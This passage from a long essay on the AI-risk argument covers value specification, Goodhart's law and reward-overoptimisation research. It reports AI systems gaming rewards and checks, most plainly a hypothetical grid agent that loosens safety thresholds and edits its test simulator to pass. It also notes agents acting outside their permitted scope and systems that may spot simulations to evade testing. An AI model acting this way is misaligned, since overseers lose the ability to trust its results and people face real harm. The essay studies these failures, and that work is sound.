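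The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) raises a more practical doubt. Citing evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, most ways of building a very intelligent machine would also give it some moral sensitivity. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it would lower the probability above, which matters more. Dung again answers that moral ability doesn't bring moral motivation. Whether this works against Railton depends on whether responding to ethical considerations includes being motivated by them. Someone who responds appropriately to another person's pain would ordinarily try to relieve it.

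Olle Häggström (2018) describes an argument for the opposite conclusion that draws on metaethics, the study of what morality is. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that they are knowable, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know what was right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung adds that people who hold the first view are less likely to hold the second.

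Dung thinks this misreads the claim about motivation, which concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Philosophers who accept the claim already have to explain people who can discuss ethics expertly but are unmoved by it. They say that such people don't really make moral judgements, or don't fully grasp the concepts. They could say the same of a machine that called killing wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't stop the machine from killing everyone.

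Current practice gives the thesis some support. Dung observes that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, even a silly one, as with game-playing programs that go round in circles collecting points. But he leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce broad, real-world competence. It is also unclear how far the point applies beyond reinforcement learning. This matters for language models, which learn a great deal by predicting human writing before developers use any reward to shape their behaviour.

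### The dispute over language models

By 2023, people could test part of this disagreement on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. It usually answered ethical questions sensibly and did what users meant when their wording was loose. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about alignment.

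Barnett wrote about a problem he called value identification, which lies between getting a machine to understand human values and getting it to care about them. To solve it, developers need an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 does answer, in words people can read, and Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". They would still have to get a machine to pursue the outcomes that the function rated as good, and Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also said repeatedly that he was not claiming MIRI had expected machines to be unable to understand people.

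Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that getting something into a machine's preferences is different from getting it into the machine's predictions, and much harder. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need ball bearings, but better ones should not make anyone much more hopeful of building it. In making this comparison he assumes what is in dispute, since perpetual motion is impossible and nobody has shown that giving machines good preferences is.

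Nate Soares, also of MIRI, objected instead that GPT-4's answers to ethical dilemmas told people little about the hard part of specifying values, which is to pick out something that remains good when a powerful system optimises for it. Knowing to call an ambulance when a friend goes into labour and the car has a flat tyre isn't enough to design a good civilisation. Barnett answered that GPT-4's grasp of morality went far beyond such cases and that ordinary people presumably could identify what was worth optimising for. Soares said they couldn't, at least not directly, though sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly, for example by working out how a machine should defer to their considered judgement.

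Another participant objected that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The reply was that a stranger lacks context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas developers could build a model's judgement into the machine's own planning. That seems right, and it makes a model more useful than a stranger. But the machine would then be searching for plans that the model rates highly, which is a harsher test of the model's judgement than a user's questions.

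### What the earlier texts support

MIRI's writings before GPT-4 clearly separate understanding from motivation. Bensinger's 2013 post is titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In a 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI wrote that it isn't enough to build a system clever enough to work out the intended goal. As an example, it said that people who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction don't then come to abhor contraceptives. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* fits this reading too. The Outcome Pump it describes has no mind, so it doesn't misunderstand anyone. He concludes that a safe genie would have to share the wisher's values, which is a condition on what it wants.

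The same body of work also presents specification as a difficulty in its own right. In the 2017 agenda, MIRI called writing out the operators' full intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", and proposed that machines learn them instead. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then separated learning a good objective from making sure the machine pursues it, and said most of the critical work lay in these two tasks.

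A third text is harder to classify. On Arbital, a website that explained MIRI's ideas, one page describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and calculates the universe's true value to people. According to the page, finding such a function "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett reads this as evidence that MIRI saw specification as central. But the function would have to evaluate every arrangement of matter, which is much harder than judging a paragraph of text, as GPT-4 does. Barnett replies that MIRI can't reasonably have demanded superhuman moral judgement, because in Yudkowsky's essay on wishes the judgements to be captured are ones an ordinary person would make.

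Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger are right that they never predicted machines that wouldn't understand people, and people who cite GPT-4's comprehension against them are attacking a view they didn't hold. Barnett is right that they described two hard problems and that progress on specification should count for something. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky argues that an essay about what AIs can't do would have used an AI as its central example. This is a weak defence, because a story about a genie can be about machines, and he goes on in the same note to apply the essay's point to superintelligence.

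Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had welcomed someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspects that the expectation that this ability would come late explains much of the old pessimism. If machines came to understand people only just before they became uncontrollable, nobody would have time to use that understanding. Developers of language models work in the opposite order from Bensinger's programmers. The model first learns what people mean, and the developers then shape how it behaves, while they can still retrain it or switch it off.

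That is probably the most important point in Barnett's favour, and it weakens the argument about the seed. How much easier it makes alignment depends on how much of the problem was specifying what to optimise for. In the exchange, Soares estimated that choosing something worth optimising for was less than 20% of the problem. By his estimate, even a complete solution to that part would leave most of the work, and he didn't think GPT-4 had supplied one.

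A year later, Barnett restated his view in a way that depended less on who had said what. He wrote that around 2015, people on the forum LessWrong commonly imagined that developers would give a general AI a specific goal, which it would pursue to its logical extreme. Today's language models usually do what users mean. This argument is stronger than the one about value functions because it concerns how the models act, and acting on people's intentions is what Yudkowsky said was hard.

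### Whether human values are easy to learn

Before GPT-4 existed, the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked why machines couldn't learn human preferences as they learn other things. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he points out that machine learning already produces nuanced behaviour that nobody can specify precisely. Some systems recognise faces, though nobody can write down what a face looks like, and others fly helicopters.

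Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that human values are easy to learn, since human writing is full of moral judgements and language models already share most common-sense ones, so they expect a model to absorb human values well before it acquires dangerous capabilities. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope mostly explains why Yudkowsky's arguments fail to show that alignment is impossible with current methods, rather than proposing a new method.

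Learning early is an advantage only if the lesson reaches the model's motives. One contributor to the Barnett discussion put the difficulty in terms of *conditional complexity*, the amount of extra information needed to single out a goal once a system already has a good model of the world. Call this $K(g \mid W)$ for a goal $g$ and a world model $W$, measured in bits. Suppose two goals lead to equally good behaviour in training, and training favours simpler ones in proportion to $2^{-K}$. Then the odds of getting the intended goal $g_1$ instead of a rival $g_2$ are

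$$\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} = 2^{\,K(g_2\mid W)\,-\,K(g_1\mid W)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rich understanding of people reduces the information needed to specify "do what people mean" from 10,000 bits to 20. If it also reduces "do what people will approve of" to 17 bits, the formula still makes the second goal eight times as likely. Better understanding makes both goals easier to learn, but their relative likelihood depends on the difference in bits. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real model, and training may not favour simplicity in quite this way, so the formula doesn't show that a model would learn the second goal. But "human values are easy to learn" is an incomplete argument for safety unless those values are also easier to learn than the alternatives that fit the training equally well.

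Pope's remedy for bad behaviour is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A reader of Pope's essay remarked that this assumes developers want an aligned system, and some may not. It also assumes that developers can recognise bad actions. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal, as it did with the CoinRun agent. Still, careful rewards rule out many rival goals, and each one ruled out makes the system more likely to learn the intended goal.

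Pessimists face a gap in their evidence as well. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Developers trained the model to predict text, but knowing its training and output isn't enough to know what goes on inside it. If good behaviour never counts as evidence that a machine cares, the claim that it doesn't care risks becoming impossible to test. A reasonable middle position is that good behaviour is evidence, but weaker evidence for situations unlike those where people observed it.

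### MIRI's current case

*The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's current argument, predicts that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals because developers are unable to choose the goals it ends up with. This argument does not rely on machines misunderstanding people. *The Problem* also claims that AI capabilities won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way, that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

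Soares had already described this inability in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*. His example is a machine that maximises diamonds, a goal without the subtlety of human values. People often suggest training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, but Soares wants to know how to get a mind that cleanly pursues one objective, as opposed to "a pile of kludges". People may not need such a mind, however. A machine with mixed but mostly decent motives would fall short of Soares's standard and might still be safe to live with, as most people are.

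Yudkowsky and Soares took up that possibility in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, summarises them as arguing that current training methods leave an AI with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happened to earn high reward. These drives agree with human wishes only in the circumstances that shaped them, so they produce good behaviour in training but lead to catastrophe when the system becomes more powerful or meets very different inputs.

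Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but is less worried by it than Yudkowsky and Soares are. He isn't sure that the drives would be so alien. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison, shaped creatures that had no concept of genetic fitness for it to turn into a motive. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so concepts such as honesty and kindness are at least available to it when training shapes its preferences.

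Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has suggested that animal breeding would be a better comparison than natural selection. If careful breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, and monitored the results, they would quite likely succeed across the range of behaviour humans now show. He thinks the process could plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. The comparison supports considerable optimism about systems that resemble today's, but less about superintelligence, which is by definition far outside the range that anyone has bred or tested for.

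### Which claim the argument needs

Three claims run through this dispute, and people on both sides often argue against one while their opponents are defending another.

Mitchell attributed to alignment researchers the view that a machine cannot work out what people want. The existential argument doesn't depend on this view, and language models have made it untenable for ordinary requests. It remains plausible for questions on which people have no settled view, such as what the distant future should contain, but a machine could be useful without trying to shape the distant future.

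*The machine can discern what people want but isn't moved by it.* This is Bensinger's genie, and if it were true of a sufficiently powerful system, the argument could proceed. The ordinary behavior of language models is evidence against it as a general description, although some AI agents have noted that an act was outside their permitted scope and then done it anyway. Anyone who defends it for today's models has to explain their good behavior some other way, such as a learned tendency to seek approval, and find evidence that distinguishes this explanation from the models being moved by what people want.

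*The machine cares about what people want, but only in familiar situations.* One of Barnett's critics came close to this view. He granted that current models care about people's preferences, but worried about whether more powerful systems would do so robustly, without also caring about other things or failing under much greater optimisation pressure. This claim is compatible with everything Barnett observed, and the second step of the existential argument now needs to establish at least this much.

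The argument is harder to refute because it assumes less, but that doesn't make its conclusion likely. A model that became clumsy in unfamiliar surroundings, or stopped and asked for help, would fit the claim without hurting anybody. For the failure to be catastrophic, the system has to pursue the wrong goal competently, as the CoinRun agent did, and do so when a great deal is at stake. The worst case is a system that gets its first real opportunity to act without people being able to stop it. Developers can't safely test a system by giving it that opportunity. They can simulate it, but a system that understands people well may also be good at recognising a simulation.

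## How stronger optimisation turns a small error into a large loss

A slightly wrong objective does little harm while the search for high scores is weak. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, for example, did the most harm when it strongly favoured distance. The third step of the existential argument is that stronger optimisation widens the gap between the result and what people wanted. This is true in some mathematical models and false in others, so much of the work on this step looks for the conditions under which it is true.

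### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, to Strathern in 1997.

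In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines. *Regressional Goodhart* occurs because a measure matches the goal imperfectly, so selecting the highest scores partly selects for errors. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets some tall people who can't play. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. If longer answers were better in every example used to train a reward model, it may score ten pages above a good paragraph. *Causal Goodhart* occurs when the measure and the goal go together only because something else causes both. If pupils with many books at home do well only because their parents read with them, sending every family a box of books won't improve anyone's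 marks. *Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when someone games the measure for their own ends. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* recounts that the authorities in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

These mechanisms differ a great deal in how much damage they can do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple regressional case. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. An output with proxy score $\hat x$ then has an expected true value of

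$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true value, an output that scores 4 points above average has a true value only about 2 points above average. More optimisation still improves the true result, however far it goes, so an argument for catastrophe can't rest on this kind of noise alone. *Embedded Agency* describes it as probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores. The extremal form is more worrying, since behaviour can change sharply as a system grows more powerful, often with little or no warning.

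### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that ignores some of what people care about. They describe the state of the world, $s$, by $L$ attributes, and people's true utility $U$ rises with each of them. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, so only states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute $k$ also has a minimum, $b_k$. People give a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how the robot searches.

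Their Theorem 1 covers the case in which this process settles down to some final state $s^*$. Every attribute that the proxy leaves out then ends at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has maximised the proxy, but an attribute the proxy omits is still above its minimum. The robot could reduce that attribute a little further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy score, so the score was not at its maximum. Omitted attributes fall to their minimum because they compete for resources with the attributes the proxy counts, even if the robot has no goal of reducing them.

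This need not be bad overall. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, people might care so little about the missing attributes that the final state is the best one available. Theorem 2 gives a condition for real harm, which is that the set of states

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is *compact* for every level of utility $u$. Here that means the set includes its own boundary and doesn't run off to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if someone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, one can name any level of utility, however terrible, and optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring people down to it, provided that the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. When the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this guarantee breaks down. One common reason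 for the condition to hold is diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less compared with what it costs.

An invented example shows how the loss depends on the shape of people's preferences. Ten units of a resource are split between two things, $a$ and $b$, and the proxy counts only $a$. The last two columns give the true utility under two assumptions about what people want.

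| Split between $a$ and $b$ | Proxy score | True utility if it is $\ln a + \ln b$ | True utility if it is $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 3.04 | 4.38 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 8 and 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9.99 and 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | falls without limit | 3.16 |

Both columns use the same proxy and the same search. Starting from a split of 3 and 7, the proxy is a good guide at first, because people would gain from having more of $a$. After 5 and 5, following it makes them worse off. With logarithms the result is ruinous, since no amount of $a$ can make up for having no $b$. With square roots people end up 29% below the best they could have had, a real but tolerable loss.

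Because $\ln a + \ln b$ equals $\ln(ab)$, the ruinous logarithmic column is the case in which values multiply. That assumption made Yudkowsky's claim about fragile values plausible. The square-root column is a case in which values are added. The mathematics therefore shows what follows if human values are fragile, but not that they are.

The loss in the logarithmic column also comes late, which makes the problem harder to notice. Raising the proxy from 5 to 8 lowers the true result by only 0.45, and nearly all the damage comes in the last two units. People who checked the true result before then would have seen an improvement followed by a slight decline.

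Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the last is extremely hard to measure. In the simulation, the designers reward only the first two. True utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and it eventually falls whichever two attributes they reward. The loss is moderate, though. By the example's formulas, the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If everything goes to two attributes and the other two drop to zero, the total is about 14.

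Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this loss. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, but it would then have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Or people could keep changing the proxy. In the logarithmic example, they would reward $a$ until the split reached 5 and 5, and then stop the robot or start rewarding $b$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its objective. Wiener's warning in 1960 was about machines that act too quickly for people to react.

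### How far the theorem reaches

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for harm, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

He makes the first point with a world that contains only happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. True utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither can go below zero. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, because true utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, because utility rises from 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. The loss is limited in this example because beauty can't fall below zero, and the theorem guarantees disaster only where the minimum is low enough.

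The condition is too strong because it can't hold when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth sees no reason why a proxy should be safe just because such a limit exists. An education policy that maximises test scores can leave pupils worse off even if there is a worst possible education.

He proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The condition also requires much less of human preferences than compactness does. They need only order states from better to worse, and the ordering may have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection, that people's values may not fit on a single numerical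 scale, therefore barely weakens this version of the argument.

Actual Balance is very easy to satisfy when the missing attribute is human survival, because people are alive now and hardly anyone would trade that survival for a higher proxy score. The doubtful parts of the argument are then the assumptions behind Theorem 1. The proxy must give no weight to human survival, keeping people alive must use resources that could raise the score, and the system must keep optimising until it can gain nothing more. Neth stresses that the results concern the long run and do not show how quickly it arrives. A system that people replace every six months may never get near the end state. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that research on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, has not directly addressed which models would be informative about extinction, though other theorems since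 then have dealt with catastrophe specifically.

The model is also limited to proxies that omit at least one attribute. Neth points out that a proxy may respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility function. For example, true utility might be a weighted sum $\alpha x + \beta y$, and someone who doesn't know the weights might use $x + y$ instead. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this case, because the proxy includes every attribute.

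Whether such a proxy is safe depends on the kind of error it contains. In the ten-unit example with logarithms, suppose the proxy is $2\ln a + \ln b$, which counts $a$ twice as heavily as people do. The system settles on about 6.7 units of $a$ and 3.3 of $b$, and true utility is 3.10 instead of 3.22. If the proxy is instead $2a + b$, every unit of $a$ earns more than a unit of $b$, so the system puts all ten units into $a$. The result is as bad as if the proxy had left out $b$. Both proxies give $a$ too much weight, but only the first reflects how terrible it is to run out of $b$.

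Many proxies in current use are of this broader type. A reward model trained on people's choices between answers responds at least a little to most of what raters notice, so its mistakes are likely to be in how much weight it gives each attribute and in the shape of its reward function, as well as in what raters couldn't see. Theorems about omitted attributes can't predict how such a model behaves under strong optimisation, so experiments are needed to find out.

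### Measuring the effect

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse on the true objective. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: managing road traffic, setting a city's COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave a consideration the wrong weight. Others replaced it with a related one, or measured it over only part of the simulation. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As checks, they also varied training time, how finely the agents could control their actions and how well they could observe their surroundings.

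The true reward fell as capability rose for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which briefly slowed the cars already there. Agents with larger networks held the car on the slip road indefinitely. This raised the average speed, because many more cars were on the main road, but it also raised the average commute time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

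These sudden shifts are the finding that matters most to the existential argument. Someone who had tested only the small networks would have seen a sensible agent that improved with size, with no reason to expect the change. A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward didn't prevent it, since the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks Pan and colleagues examined, including ones in which the agent exploited the difference. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, but each method did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

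The count of five should be treated with some caution. The true reward didn't fall for the other four flawed rewards. In one version of Riverraid, which rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, more capable agents also scored more points in the game. In other cases, whether a result counts as a loss depends on what the experimenters chose as the true objective. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. A doctor might have called this a success, but Pan and colleagues recorded it as a failure because they had taken the true objective to be the treatment's expected cost to a patient with little money.

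Gao and colleagues studied the kind of reward model used to train language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

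They optimised with reinforcement learning and, separately, with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. The divergence is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move further apart. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

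The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

fitted the gold scores well, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the optimised system is worse than the original model. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so it made a genuine prediction. They attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. Taken literally, both formulas predict an unlimited loss under unlimited optimisation,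 but the experiment covers only a small part of that range.

Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. A larger language model did not make the problem worse, which is surprising given Pan and colleagues' results. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was about the same. They tested only two sizes, but the comparison suggests that making a system more capable doesn't automatically mean training pushes it harder towards its proxy.

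The experiment may underestimate the problem in two ways. It measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but in ordinary use there would also be a gap between the gold model and what people want. It also leaves out the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which a system deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so extending the 2022 curves to them would require new measurements.

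The basic pattern has held up in later work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 with training methods that use no separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues also repeated the gold-model design with newer systems to find out how much the data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection achieved for any n up to 8,192.

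That peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This is extremely slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, then going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. The fit was very good, though for the smallest proxies $\log M$ did about equally well. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, the gain is at most

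$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is how much true rewards vary, $K$ is the distance in nats and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The amount of useful optimisation therefore rises only with the logarithm of the data. Developers who double their computing power every few months, but not their stock of human judgements, would soon have more optimisation available than their data can support.

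The same theorem shows that, in this model, a proxy can exist for which the true reward levels off under extra optimisation instead of falling. This proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given all the comparisons, so it gives no credit to answers about which the comparisons provide no information. Limited data therefore doesn't have to lead to harm if the proxy properly accounts for uncertainty. Building such a proxy requires an accurate picture of how true rewards are distributed. The theorem assumes a bell curve, but Aouad and colleagues looked at the gold scores for four of their prompts and found that none quite followed one. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and never trained a model on the proxy, so they did not test reinforcement learning.

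### Extreme errors and the penalty for distance

If systems go wrong by moving too far from the model they started as, an obvious remedy is to charge them for the distance. Developers often train a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues tried this and found that it worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they noted that the result might depend on the settings they used. Stopping early is still useful, but developers need to know when to stop, and in ordinary use there is no gold model to tell them.

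Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a deeper problem that depends on how common extreme errors are. Human height has a *light tail*, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a *heavy tail*, since many people are more than ten times as rich as the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in a reward have a light tail, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. When the errors have a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

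The reason is that the KL divergence increases very little when a policy changes only its rare behaviour. Suppose the chance that the reward overrates an output by more than $x$ points is $1/x^2$. The original model then produces an output overrated by more than a million points about once in a trillion attempts. A new policy could produce one once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average reward would go up by at least 1,000 points, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.02 nats. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers moves a system ten times as far. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, gaining the same 1,000 points from them would take at least 500,000 nats, by the inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. A KL penalty strong enough to stop a policy from exploiting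 bell-curve errors would therefore do little to stop it from exploiting rare, extreme ones.

"Catastrophic" has a narrower meaning here than in the existential argument. The policy in Kwa and colleagues' theorem is no better than the model it started from, so the optimisation is wasted, but the result is not a disaster. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law *weak* when too much optimisation is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one applies. For a system that takes actions, the harm may depend on what the rare behaviour is. A chatbot that writes nonsense once in a thousand answers is a nuisance. If an agent with access to a bank's payment system behaves normally 999 times and empties an account on the thousandth, the KL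 divergence is just as small, because it measures how often behaviour changes and not how much damage the change does.

Kwa and colleagues also searched real reward models for extreme errors and found results consistent with light tails. This is evidence against this failure in the models they measured, but it doesn't rule out the kind of decline Gao and colleagues observed. A reward model whose errors grow steadily as answers become stranger can steer a system towards worse answers without ever making one enormous error.

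Kwa and colleagues expect that future rewards may be heavy-tailed, because heavy tails are common in the real world. A reward model's rating of an essay stays within a fairly narrow range, but an agent rewarded for trading profits, or for how many people share its posts, could earn more from a single event than from everything else it does. A mistake in recording that event could be equally large.

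## When a loss becomes a catastrophe: the formal results

Developers can usually repair reward hacking by changing the objective, so anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why developers couldn't keep doing this. Marklund and colleagues address this question in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, arguing that a patch only removes a failure someone has already identified, and that a capable system in a complex environment can fail in more ways than anyone could list beforehand.

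In their energy-grid example, the utility company rewards its coding agent for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This raises both the agent's score and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both changes once it knew about them, but the agent would still be searching for ways to lower the outage count and might, for instance, change what the software records as an outage.

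### Judging outcomes and judging actions

The company's reward is a *consequentialist* objective, because it scores the outcome regardless of how the agent achieved it. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. The company could, for example, reward the grid agent for submitting the change a good human engineer would have submitted. Such an agent would have little reason to touch the simulator, but it also wouldn't discover a way of running the grid that no engineer had thought of. Marklund and colleagues see the potential for such discoveries as the great attraction of consequentialist objectives. A designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the system could then use methods the designer would never have accepted.

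On this account, the danger comes from competence. An agent that took random actions would probably do the grid little harm, because even writing a change that the company would accept takes considerable skill. This is partly because the company checks changes before it uses them. A random agent with direct control of a hospital's drug pumps could kill patients within minutes. The account therefore assumes a setting in which random behaviour is safe. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that random actions could be very harmful in some environments.

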